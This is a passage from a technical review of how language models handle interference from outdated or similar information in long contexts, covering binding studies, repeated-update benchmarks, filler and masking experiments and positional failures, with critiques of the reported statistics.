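The score of 9.5 for the wrong contract's clause was an assumption. A real model might score it far lower if it has strongly linked each notice period to its supplier. Researchers call this linking *binding*, and some recent work studies it by altering a model's internal state and observing how the answer changes.

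In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that nine open models tie related items together in three ways. For example, a model might read that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then be asked what Tim loves. It can work out that Tim is in the fourth pair and take the food or drink from that position, look for the pair that contains the name "Tim", or use a pointer that leads straight to "tea". The pointer matters most for questions such as "Who loves tea?", because "Tim" comes before "tea" and a token can't take in information from later tokens.

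To test which of the three the model used, they ran it on a second list in which Joe loved ale, Ann loved pie and Pete loved jam, and asked what Ann loved. They took the model's internal state from just before it answered and copied it into the model's run on the first list. If the state contained a position, the model should answer "jam", which is second in the first list. If it contained the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it contained a pointer, the model should answer "pie".

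In lists of 20 groups, position largely determined the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. Many of the others came from groups close to the indicated position. A simulation that combined all three ties matched one model's answer probabilities with a score of 0.95 out of 1. One that used position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating all groups as equally likely. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) reports the same weakness in the middle of lists, although in one of the same models.

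*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found separate signals for order and for word identity in the queries and keys. A clause might therefore get a high score because it names the right supplier, or because it is in roughly the right place. If the clause doesn't name the supplier, as often happens in contracts that define "the Supplier" on page one, the model may have to rely more on position, which would make the neighboring contract a likely source of error.

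Unrelated text can also weaken these ties. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the position signal nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the tie through the name weakened too. This makes intrusions a less reliable sign of interference, because filler could weaken the ties enough that the model picks a neighboring value. But they observed the weakening in one small model whose internal state they had altered, so it doesn't show how often filler causes such errors in normal use.

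A model can also give a wrong answer while its internal state still holds the right one. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models eight pairs of words, then 64 random tokens, then a question about one pair. They trained a *probe*, a simple statistical tool, to read the right answer from a model's internal state. In the 14 models with enough errors to analyze, the probe found the right partner in about 32 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 12.5 percent for a random guess among the eight. Pushing the internal state toward the probe's reading raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points in eight models.

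So in some errors the correct pairing was present but the model didn't use it, as one would expect if the items compete at retrieval. For most errors the probe didn't find the pairing, which could mean that it was lost or stored in a form the probe couldn't detect. The probe also did little better than guessing when a later instruction had replaced the original pairing, a case closer to the blood-pressure readings than to the contracts.

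### When capacity is itself interference

In some models of memory, interference is the only thing that limits capacity. An *associative memory* stores all its items on top of one another in the same connections. Suppose it stores each supplier's notice period under a list of numbers that represents the supplier. When given the third supplier's list, it returns the third notice period plus a trace of each of the others. The more another supplier's list overlaps with the third's, the stronger the trace of that supplier's notice period.

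If the lists don't overlap, the items don't interfere with each other. But at most 1,000 lists of 1,000 numbers can avoid overlapping with one another. Random lists overlap slightly, and the interference adds up as the number of items grows. In the best-known memory of this kind, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, recall of random patterns breaks down above about 14 patterns per 100 units. This simple kind of memory fails sooner if the patterns resemble each other.

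Attention instead keeps a separate key and content for every token, and in ordinary chat models information flows only forward, so a later contract can't change what the model stored for an earlier one. This conflicts with part of the explanation in Chattaraj and Raj, who suggest that new items partly corrupt earlier ones in small models because their representations overlap. The overlap would have to arise in later tokens, for example when the last token gathers information from several places.

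Something similar seems to happen within single tokens. *Slot Machines* (2026) tested models on sentences that required them to attach facts about two people to the same word. The smallest model, Qwen3-32B, barely beat chance, and several much larger ones often failed, although most were nearly perfect on simple control sentences. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best. Apparently, a token's list of numbers can hold a limited number of links between people and facts before a model confuses them, and the better models either have more room or use it better.

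Chattaraj and Raj also argue against a single memory capacity. Across 39 models, resistance to proactive interference correlated only weakly with resistance to retroactive interference (0.21, with a wide uncertainty range of −0.11 to 0.49). This is some evidence against one general limit behind both kinds of error, but it doesn't rule out a separate limit for each, set by how much the stored items overlap.

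In the attention formula, length is just the combined weight of many weak competitors, so the formula doesn't separate interference from capacity. The distinction is still useful for deciding what to remove. The three contracts total about 24,000 tokens. With the scores assumed above and two competing notice clauses, the right clause gets a share of 0.30. Cutting 16,000 tokens of other text but keeping both competing clauses would raise it to 0.39. Deleting only those two clauses would raise it to 0.48 and also remove the source of the "60 days".

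## Tests in which a fact is updated many times

If near-copies compete for attention, enough of them should outweigh the right passage, even if each matches the question slightly less well. The most direct test is to give a model a fact, update it repeatedly, and ask for the latest value. Models often answer with an old value, even in short texts. But the two largest experiments of this kind are harder to interpret because they ask for dozens of facts at once.

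### Up to 400 values per category

Wang and Sun used 46 categories, such as visual art, tools and landforms, with 400 words in each. Their prompt starts with a list of the categories to track, followed by a stream of lines such as "visual art: Braque" and "tools: plunger". Every category gets the same number of values, from 3 to 400, and each new value replaces the one before. With 400 values per category, the stream is 18,400 lines long. The lines are in random order, except that no category appears twice in a row. At the end, the model must give the current value of every category, and its score is the share it gets right.

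The experiments ended in May 2025 and covered about 35 models, the largest with more than 600 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Each doubling of the number of values lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Models with more than 50 billion parameters started with perfect scores. At 400 values, all but one of the models with 50 to 150 billion parameters scored zero, while the largest models as a group still did better.

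Competition for attention would produce roughly this shape. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, analyze a one-layer model in which the chance of giving a value equals its share of attention. If the current value scores d points above each of k old ones, the chance of a correct answer is:

`1 / (1 + k × exp(−d))`

With a lead of 3.9 points for the current value, this gives 91 percent for 5 old values, 50 percent for 50 and 9 percent for 500. Each of these tenfold increases in the number of old values lowers the percentage by about 41 percentage points, even though the lead stays the same.

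The curve changed when Wang and Sun presented the updates in strict order instead of shuffling them. Accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then dropped abruptly to nearly zero. Each category had as many old values as in the shuffled version, so the number of old values alone doesn't determine when a model fails. The abrupt drop also doesn't fit the formula, which predicts a gradual decline.

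The errors also changed as the number of updates grew. With few updates, wrong answers were mostly values from just before the final value. With more updates, they came from further back. At the highest counts, according to Wang and Sun's revised version for a 2026 workshop, they clustered on the earliest values, and models increasingly gave values that had never appeared. Interference predicts intrusions of old values, but the invented values look more like the result of a capacity limit.

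The researchers compared models using an Interference Endurance Score, the area under a model's accuracy curve on the logarithmic scale. Among 30 open models, size predicted this score but the length of the context window did not. In 19 models with windows of about 128,000 tokens, the correlation between size and score was 0.67. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, did no better than ordinary models of the same total size and often did worse.

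In another experiment, each category had 20 values, which the researchers lengthened by joining words, as in "BraqueBasquiatPopart". Accuracy fell below 40 percent for every model with ten-word values, and below 5 percent for nearly all of them with forty-word values. Wang and Sun conclude that extra updates, extra categories and longer values all use up one limited resource. But ordinary copying errors could explain the effect of longer values. A model that copied each word correctly 91 percent of the time would get 39 percent of ten-word values right and 2 percent of forty-word values.

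### What the fixed-length experiment proves

More updates also make the text longer, so the main experiment can't separate interference from a capacity limit. Wang and Sun therefore ran a version with a fixed text length. The text contains all 46 categories, with either 125 or 350 values each, but the prompt asks about only some of the categories. In a companion experiment, the text contains only the categories the prompt asks about. The table shows three of the conditions with 125 values.

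| Categories in the text | Lines of text | Old values per category | Answers required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 124 | 2 |
| 46 | 5,750 | 124 | 2 |
| 46 | 5,750 | 124 | 46 |

When the text contained all 46 categories, accuracy fell as models were asked for more of them. Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model from Meta, was nearly 100 percent accurate when asked for two categories and less than 5 percent accurate when asked for all 46. Wang and Sun take this as evidence that interference limits accuracy independently of the length of the text.

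The experiment shows that neither a long text nor old values are enough to make a model fail. Each category had just as many old values when Maverick answered almost perfectly as when it failed. The only difference was that the model had to look up 46 values instead of two and write a much longer answer. That might increase competition between the categories, or it might just create more opportunities for error. Asking the 46 questions in separate requests would help to distinguish these explanations.

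Comparing the first two rows gives better evidence about length. Adding 5,500 lines about other categories made little difference as long as the model still had to give two answers. Those lines share the evidence's format, so they resemble it more than neutral filler would. Since even they did little harm, length alone probably didn't cause the failures.

Guo and colleagues isolated the effect of old values by varying their number while keeping the prompt's length and the question the same. They updated a single variable and filled the remaining space with unrelated lines. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was almost perfect when the value never changed, but its accuracy fell as more old values replaced the unrelated lines. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable, and none was invented. GPT-4o and two models with about 70 billion parameters also made errors with 64 old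 values in 320 lines, but all three answered every prompt of that length correctly when it contained no updates. Interference predicts this pattern, and a capacity limit doesn't explain it.

Small models can fail in this way even when the text is very short. *Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) tested models on one attribute of one person, such as a favorite color, in prompts of at most a few hundred tokens. Phi-3.5-mini was right 62 percent of the time when the prompt gave eight successive values for the attribute, and Mistral-7B was right 44 percent of the time with sixteen. Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 96 percent or above with up to 32 values and dropped to 81 percent with 64.

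They also tested compressed versions of the models, which store each parameter in fewer bits to save memory. With 4-bit compression, Qwen's accuracy at 64 values dropped further, to 68 percent. Its average over all the questions fell only from 97.6 to 96.5 percent, so an overall score can hide a large increase in interference. The extra harm appeared with words but not with numbers, so it may not apply to notice periods.

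### Telling a model to forget

Wang and Sun also tried to reduce interference by inserting instructions into the stream, usually after most of the old values. In different versions, they told the model to forget all earlier updates to a category, told it to focus on what followed, announced that a new session was starting, or asked it to work out which part of the text mattered. None of these helped much. At 100 updates, the instruction to forget changed accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy. The errors also shifted, clustering on the values just before the instruction.

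Asking models for a plan didn't help either. They could correctly state that the answer was at the end of the stream and still fail to give it. In three of four comparisons, the version of a model that reasons step by step before answering did no better than the ordinary version.

Accuracy did improve when the researchers inserted a question about the current values, a made-up reply from the assistant, and a new user message introducing the remaining updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45. It improved even though the made-up reply added more wrong values, which suggests that models treat a completed exchange as a boundary. Accuracy still fell as updates accumulated. The method also makes models give less weight to all the earlier material, which would be a problem for the buyer, whose first two contracts are still in force.

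Wang and Sun contrast these results with those in people, who show a plateau and benefit from instructions to forget. But they tested no people, and nobody in the human studies they cite had to report 46 values from thousands of lines. People would probably do badly at that too. Instructions to forget seem to have done little for these models, but the comparison doesn't show that people would do better on the same task.

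Mentioning an old value can make a model more likely to answer with it, even if the mention calls it outdated. In one of Guo and colleagues' dialogues, a user prefers visual learning, switches to reading, and later remarks that "visual" is no longer current. Asked for the latest preference, Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual". Across such dialogues, moving the remark closer to the question raised the share of answers that gave the old value from 15 to 37 percent. GPT-4o never gave the old value, wherever the remark was placed. So with a weaker model, a user who writes "ignore the 60 days from the second contract" may make the answer "60 days" more likely.

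Adding a reminder of the current value just before the question is more effective. In tests by Guo and colleagues, this raised Mistral-7B's score from 5 to 98 percent, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 42 to 65. They also directly raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones, which brought the same Llama model to 89 percent. Both methods need a program to identify the current value beforehand, so they are more useful for diagnosing the problem than for solving it.

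The attention change worked, which suggests that the right value was available and the model failed to select it. Consistent with this, a probe of Qwen's internal state gave the current value an average probability of 85 percent when the model answered with an old one. But Ravulapalli and colleagues found that their probe did little better than guessing after an instruction had replaced a pairing. Whether a probe can recover the current value may depend on the task or on how researchers train the probe.

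### The first value or the last

Chattaraj and Raj used the same kind of stream, with 46 categories and between 3 and 300 values in each. They tested retroactive interference by asking for the first value of each category, and proactive interference by asking for the last value in the same streams. They report full results for 39 models.

With three values per category, average accuracy was 94 percent on both questions. Accuracy on the first value was 96 percent at 50 presentations, then fell to 73 percent at 100, 46 percent at 200 and 25 percent at 300. Accuracy on the last value was 3 percent at 300.

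They also gave each model two endurance scores, one for each question, with a maximum of about 188. Every model scored higher on the first value than on the last. The gap was largest for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, which scored 186.4 on the first value and 22.0 on the last. Claude 4.5 Opus had a much smaller gap, with scores of 178.4 and 170.3.

Chattaraj and Raj attribute this to a bias in attention toward early text, since every later token can attend to it. The reason may be simpler. Information flows only forward through the text, so when a model reads a value, it can detect that no other value of that category came before, but not that none will follow. It has to identify the last value later, when all the old values are also in the context. This wouldn't put the third contract at a disadvantage if the question named the supplier, since the model could then find the clause without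 identifying which contract came last.

### Missing answers and two-peaked scores

Chattaraj and Raj sorted the errors into five kinds. They included results from 15 models that didn't complete all the levels. The figures are percentages of the wrong answers to each question.

| Kind of error | First value asked | Last value asked |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8 | 42.5 |
| Another value from the same category | 46.0 | 56.1 |
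| Value from a different category | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Value that never appeared | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Near match | 1.8 | 0.7 |

They argue that models fail to give the first value because it has been lost, and the last because older values intrude. But the difference lies mainly in how often a model gave no value at all. Among the wrong answers that did contain a value, about 93 percent were intrusions from the same category when the question was about the first value, and 97 percent when it was about the last.

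Interference can cause a missing answer, as it does in people, but so can a limit on the length of the reply or an answer in an unexpected format. Open refusals made up only 8.6 percent of the missing answers about last values, and less than 4 percent of all errors on that question. Chattaraj and Raj dropped every session in which they could extract values for fewer than half the categories, and they don't say how many they dropped for each model. The table may therefore understate missing answers.

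This may matter most for o1. Its endurance score of 22.0 is exactly what a model would get by scoring 100 percent at three values and zero at every higher level, if straight lines join the tested levels. Other curves could produce the same number, but o4-mini, another reasoning model, also has 22.0. It would be very odd for a model to name the first of 300 values perfectly but never the last of ten. A likelier explanation is that o1 ran out of room while reasoning, or that the scoring program couldn't read its answers. Reasoning models in Wang and Sun's experiments also ran out of room for output, at around 100 updates or fewer.

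Some of the published numbers also conflict. GPT-5 and o1 have the same first-value score, 186.4, although at 300 presentations o1 was right every time and GPT-5 was right only 38 percent of the time. With 38 percent accuracy at that point, GPT-5 could have scored at most about 182. Llama 3.2 3B reportedly got 0 percent with three values and 76 percent with 300, but any kind of interference would make accuracy fall as values are added.

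These problems affect the paper's main argument for two separate processes, which is the weak correlation of 0.21 between the two scores. Chattaraj and Raj class six of the 39 models as reasoning models, and most of these six combine very high first-value scores with low last-value scores. Without them, the published scores give a correlation of 0.48, with an uncertainty range of about 0.16 to 0.71, so the remaining models that are good at one question tend to be good at the other. Leaving out models after seeing the results is risky, but the paper's conclusion is also weak because it depends on six doubtful scores.

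The two-peaked results are another reason for caution. With 200 or more values, a model asked for the last ones tended to get either more than 85 percent or less than 5 percent of them right in a session. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention has to commit to either early or recent values. But each session contains 46 categories, and if a model had an even, independent chance on each, nearly all its sessions would score between 30 and 70 percent. For scores to fall near zero or 100 percent, something must have affected all the answers in a session together, such as how the model understood the question or whether its reply was in the right format. High-scoring sessions must also have been rare at 300 values, because with an average of 3 percent, at most about one in 28 could have scored above 85 percent.

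The basic finding is probably still correct, because all 39 models did better on the first value, including many whose scores show no sign of these problems. The size of the gap is much less certain, and 3 percent isn't a good estimate of how often a model can find the latest of 300 values when asked for just one.

### Where the two papers disagree

Wang and Sun argue for a single limit, while Chattaraj and Raj argue for two processes. The two claims are only partly comparable, because Wang and Sun never asked for the first value. They infer a single limit because accuracy declines in a similar way with more updates, more categories or longer values, but different causes can produce similar curves. Chattaraj and Raj accept that two bottlenecks in a single process could explain their results. A correlation of 0.48 would fit a view between the two, in which some ability is common to both questions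 and some is specific to each.

The two studies also disagree about whether larger models are better at giving the last value. Wang and Sun found that they were. Chattaraj and Raj found that model size explained 49 percent of the differences in first-value scores but only 6 percent of those in last-value scores, and the 6 percent wasn't statistically significant. However, they had to estimate the sizes of the closed models, and they list GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano at 2,500 billion parameters each, which is hard to believe. Wang and Sun's result is more trustworthy because they analyzed only open models and left out reasoning models.

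The open-model results in Chattaraj and Raj's table suggest that size helps up to a point. In Meta's Llama 3 series, the last-value score rises from 1.0 at 1 billion parameters to 57.1 at 8 billion and 87.1 at 70 billion, then falls to 57.2 at 405 billion.

Studies disagree about how often models invent values, but this may be mostly because the researchers counted different things. Wang and Sun saw invented values become more common at high update counts, up to 400. Chattaraj and Raj found them in less than 1 percent of errors, but they combined all levels, dropped the sessions with the most missing answers and counted near matches separately. Guo and colleagues found none in their smaller test. Models seem to rarely invent values until they can barely do the task.

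The papers also disagree about which old values models return. In Chattaraj and Raj's test, when there were only three values, intrusions on the last-value question came mostly from the beginning of the sequence. Wang and Sun found that with few updates, models mostly returned the values just before the last. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with four old values, where 81 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's old-value errors were the most recent old value, compared with 25 percent by chance. Average accuracy with three values was 94 percent in Chattaraj and Raj's larger study, so its early intrusions may come mainly from the weakest models.

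### Forgetting in conversations, and a sleep-inspired method

*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ICF-Bench, a benchmark built from 2,000 multi-turn conversations, which are closer to ordinary chats than lists of unrelated words are. It measures *in-context forgetting*, the ability to disregard outdated material in the context while still using the rest. Models did well without interference and much worse with it. Those that remembered more without interference weren't better at forgetting when there was interference. The effect of context length varied between scenarios, which counts against the idea that length alone causes the errors.

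In these tests, a multiple-choice format could make interference look like some other kind of error. Guo and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on the part of ICF-Bench about changing preferences, once with free-form answers and once with multiple choice. Accuracy was almost the same in both formats, but an old preference accounted for 82 percent of the wrong free-form answers and only 29 percent of the wrong multiple-choice answers.

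In *Learning to Forget*, Xie (2026) proposes building forgetting into the model. The method, SleepGate, is inspired by how sleep seems to weaken some memories and strengthen others. One component flags stored entries that a later, similar entry appears to replace. A small network then scores how useful each entry is to keep, and the model attends less to low-scoring entries. The full design also merges or deletes old entries, but the experiments used only the reduction in attention.

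Xie tested this in March 2026 on a model with four layers and about 793,000 parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth the size of a small open chat model. The data were artificial tokens in which one item changed up to 30 times. Accuracy was 99.5 percent with 5 values, 97 percent with 10, 73.5 percent with 15 and 16.5 percent with 30.

The same model without SleepGate scored only 8 percent even with a single value and nothing to interfere with it. It evidently hadn't learned the task, so its low scores with more values are weak evidence about interference. SleepGate had the advantage of training on labels that marked outdated entries and on a separate objective for retrieving current ones. The result shows that a tiny network can learn to suppress old values up to a point, but not that this would improve a working chat model.

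Xie also offers an explanation for Wang and Sun's curve: a model that attends equally to all n values will pick the right one with probability 1/n. With three values, that would mean 33 percent accuracy, but the larger models had perfect scores. The current value must therefore have some advantage over the old ones, as in Guo and colleagues' formula.

Suppressing old entries when similar new ones arrive could also backfire with collections of documents. If SleepGate were applied to the three contracts, it might suppress the notice clauses of the first two, and the buyer would then get worse answers about them.

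### Newer models

Some newer models now pass the simple version of the test. When Guo and colleagues used one variable with 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even though it was allowed to reason briefly first. GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. A similar amount of interference lowered last-value accuracy to 3 percent in Chattaraj and Raj's test, which required 46 answers instead of one.

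Guo and colleagues needed a harder task to make newer models fail. They wrote warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, and asked what a particular slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and reached its output limit before finishing another 9. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they received the final state of the slots instead of the history.

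Guo and colleagues treat this as a more complex version of the same problem, but here the answer never appears in the log, so the model has to calculate it, and one mistake can make the result wrong. In their published example, an operation moves the contents of four slots. If that is typical, a model must get about 512 moves right to follow one item. Even if it got each move right 99.9 percent of the time, it would fail 40 percent of the time.

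One comparison comes closer to isolating the difficulty of updates. In 17 of the logs, some operations took effect only when a later line confirmed them, and Opus 4.8 got 12 of these logs right. It got 16 right when the same operations were on the same lines but the log stated each effect where it happened. With so few logs, the difference could be chance, but it suggests that a change is harder to follow when its parts are far apart, such as a contract amendment confirmed in a later email.

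## Tests that separate length from content

A chat with thirty contracts has about ten times as many tokens and notice clauses as a chat with three, so either increase could explain a drop in accuracy. Researchers who tried to separate the two effects have reached nearly opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the filler they used and the tasks they gave the models.

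### Losses when nothing competes

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems that models usually solve, split each into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. The problems were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), short programs, and a made-up task in which a model reads the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word, to check that it could still find them.

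With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them was 24 points lower than without filler. On the variables task, its accuracy dropped from 96 to 37 percent within about 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by only 8 points.

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues next used blank space as filler, and scores still fell by up to 48 points. Finally, they *masked* the filler so the model could not attend to it. Masked tokens still count toward the position numbers, so the question came 30,000 places after the evidence, as before. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

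| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

The masked tokens took no attention from the evidence, so competition with the filler can't explain these losses, but the distance between the evidence and the question might. Du and colleagues therefore also put blank space first and the evidence right next to the question, and accuracy still fell by up to 20 points. But the model could attend to the blank space in that version, so none of their conditions removed both the distance and the attention to the filler. Masking filler that comes before everything else would probably show very little, because these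 models encode the relative distances between tokens, which would be the same as in the short prompt.

Reciting a text on request is also easier than using it unprompted in the middle of a calculation, so the "perfect retrieval" in the title describes only the recitation runs. When Mistral first recited the evidence and then solved the problem from the recited text alone, its score on school mathematics at about 26,000 tokens rose from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. This method is useful, but it removes length and competition together, so it doesn't separate their effects. The variables task also includes some competition, since 47 of the 50 values in the evidence are distractors.

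Larger commercial models' scores mostly fell much less with blank space. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 had perfect scores on the variables task at every length. In school mathematics at 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. Claude lost 68 points on the exam questions but only 6 in mathematics, and this difference looks more like a problem with answer format or refusals than a general effect of length. The published rows for Claude on variables and programming are identical to the last decimal, so one is probably a misprint.

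### The secret code of the river

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (November 2026), Yinuo Liu argues that content matters more than length. Each test contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", followed by a question about the river's code. Liu built four versions of every test: the sentence alone, with neutral filler, with masked filler, and with similar sentences giving the codes of other things. The last three versions were the same length and had the river sentence in the same place.

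Liu tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The clearest results at 32,000 tokens come from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 0.96 or above with each of three neutral fillers. With similar sentences, its accuracy was between 0.11 and 0.21 at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models also lost almost no accuracy with neutral filler, though OLMo-2-1B fell to 0.91 at 2,048 tokens. Liu tested these other models only up to about 4,000 tokens.

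The comparison controls for length, because the same number of tokens did no harm in one version and ruined the answers in the other. The problem is that many of the similar sentences in a long context gave the river a different code, because Liu drew their subjects at random from 51 nouns. On average, there were 0.8 of these conflicting codes at 512 tokens, 3.2 at 2,048 and about 50 at 32,000.

The question doesn't indicate which code is correct. With 50 rivals, a model that picked a code for the river at random would be right about 2 percent of the time, and no model could do better on average unless something set the evidence apart. It is unclear why Qwen did better. The text may have contained an unintended cue, or the scoring may have been lenient. Either way, a low score on this version doesn't show that a model failed at a task it could have done.

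At shorter lengths, the effect of ambiguity can be compared with the measured loss. Liu defined the loss as the natural logarithm of how many times less probable the right code became, so a loss of 0.69 means its probability halved. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens. The last column gives the loss a model would have if it divided its probability equally among the codes for the river.

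| Rival codes in the context | Measured loss | Loss from an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |

An equal split accounts for about half of the loss. Ambiguity could account for nearly all of it, because an equal split gives the lowest average loss when the model can't tell which code is right. If a model had to choose between two codes, picked one at random and gave it 93 percent of the probability, its average loss would be 1.37, the same as Liu measured. The accuracy figures also support this explanation. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens with at least one rival, the five models were right 25 to 52 percent of the time. If the rivals are placed at random, guessing among the codes would be right about 43 percent of the time at 512 tokens and 27 percent at 2,048.

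So Liu's large losses mostly measure the effect of contradictions within a text. Users run into this when, for instance, a chat contains both an old draft and the signed version of a contract. But the buyer's three contracts are a different case, as long as the question names the supplier.

### Similar text without a contradiction

Liu also reports results for contexts where no other sentence mentioned the river. Accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.00, and adding as many as five sentences in the same format about other things made almost no difference. These results only cover contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, because every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one other sentence that mentioned the river.

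Ghaffari and colleagues tested it at ten times that length. They gave models 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, only one of which answered the question. With unrelated records as filler, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were always right. When all the records had the same format but described different entities, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9 percent and GPT-4.1's to 96.7 percent. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 22 points.

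Records about people with the same surname did less harm than records in the same format about people with unrelated names. With the same-surname records, Claude was right every time and GPT-4.1 was right 98.3 percent of the time. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the first names were still enough to tell the people apart. By that reasoning, two contracts from one template might be easier to confuse than two differently written contracts with the same supplier, though the study didn't test contracts.

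Some interference therefore remains when the question has a single answer, but in these tests it lowers a capable model's score by about 3 to 11 points, much less than the collapse in Liu's main result.

### Measured attention shares

Liu also identified the eight attention heads in each model that attended most to the evidence when it stood alone, then measured how much they attended to it in the longer versions. The evidence's share of their attention fell from 0.51–0.77, depending on the model, to 0.17–0.31 when similar sentences surrounded it.

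Across 126,473 trials of up to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of the attention share explained 35 to 58 percent of the variance in the loss, while the logarithm of the length explained 2 to 8 percent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share dropped to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

This fits the softmax formula, but the support is weaker than the percentages make it look. A rival code lowers the evidence's share of attention and also makes the question ambiguous, so lower attention and worse answers would occur together even if attention had no influence on the answer. In contexts without rival codes, the attention share explained only 2 to 10 percent of the variance, although there was little loss to explain.

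The main analysis also limited how much variance length could explain, because length varied only fourfold. But attention still explained more than length in the longer tests. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, attention explained about a third of the variance in two models, while length explained 2 or 3 percent.

Guo and colleagues changed the model's attention to see whether the answer would change too. Liu did not, so Guo's experiment is better evidence that attention affects the answer, at least for updates.

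### Hiding filler does more harm than showing it

Liu found that masking filler lowered accuracy more than showing the same filler. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96 to 99 percent of the time with visible filler and 48 to 54 percent of the time with masked filler. When the filler was random numbers, masking it lowered accuracy by 46 points, while showing it caused no drop. This suggests that masking does not measure the effect of length alone. If it did, visible filler should be at least as harmful, because it adds possible distraction to the same length.

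Liu attributes this to the huge gap that masking leaves in the position numbers, since models are never trained on such gaps. The losses that Du and colleagues found with masking may therefore come from the unfamiliar gap rather than the length of the input. The effect differs between models, and a smaller Qwen model lost much less.

Blank space is also a poor control. Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU exam questions with and without about 4,000 tokens of filler. The model scored 59.1 percent with no filler, 57.5 with visible neutral filler, 53.9 with masked filler and 36.0 with blank space. It isn't clear why blank space lowered the score so much, and it did no such harm at 2,048 tokens.

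However, the objection to masking and blanks doesn't apply to the essay experiment. Those essays were visible and unrelated to the exam questions, and Llama still scored 24 points lower with them. Liu repeated the masking test on MMLU and found losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, but didn't test visible filler on that benchmark beyond about 4,000 tokens. The neutral fillers were random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, which may be easier to ignore than an essay. Visible filler does seem to do almost no harm when a model looks up a single fact, but Liu accepts that length may still affect reasoning.

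### Reasoning inside ordinary prose

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, come closest to filling that gap. They placed whole school mathematics problems at the end or in the middle of contexts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The filler was Wikipedia and news text, other mathematics problems with worked solutions, or other problems without solutions. Each condition had 50 problems.

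The problem's position in news and encyclopedia text made almost no difference to three of the first five models, even at 64,000 tokens. But Qwen 2.5 7B scored 29 points lower with the problem in the middle of a 32,000-token context than with it at the end, and 30 points lower at 64,000 tokens. Because the filler was neutral and the gap was only 4 points at 8,000 tokens, this looks like a real effect of length. It also depended on position, since the model scored 94 percent at 64,000 tokens when the problem was at the end, even with other mathematics problems as filler.

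Du and colleagues separated the two halves of each problem, while Zhang and colleagues kept each problem whole. Combining distant pieces of text may be harder for a model than solving an intact problem, which could explain why most of the losses with ordinary prose were smaller in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

With solved problems as filler, the model MiMo-v2-Flash scored 96 percent when the problem it had to solve was at the end of 64,000 tokens and 8 percent when it was in the middle. With ordinary prose of the same length, its score did not drop. In the first five models, 76 percent of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, which is the kind of intrusion expected from interference. For problems at the end, 22 percent did, and many of those matches were probably coincidences, since the answers are often small whole numbers.

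Four newer models handled solved problems better, and three of them stayed within 6 points of their end-of-context scores at 64,000 tokens. With unsolved problems, all four still lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and the length. Ambiguity may again be part of the reason, because a model given dozens of unsolved problems may answer the last one instead of the one in the middle. Consistent with this, adding a copy of the target problem at the end of an 8,000-token context brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their normal scores.

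### Near misses with one right answer

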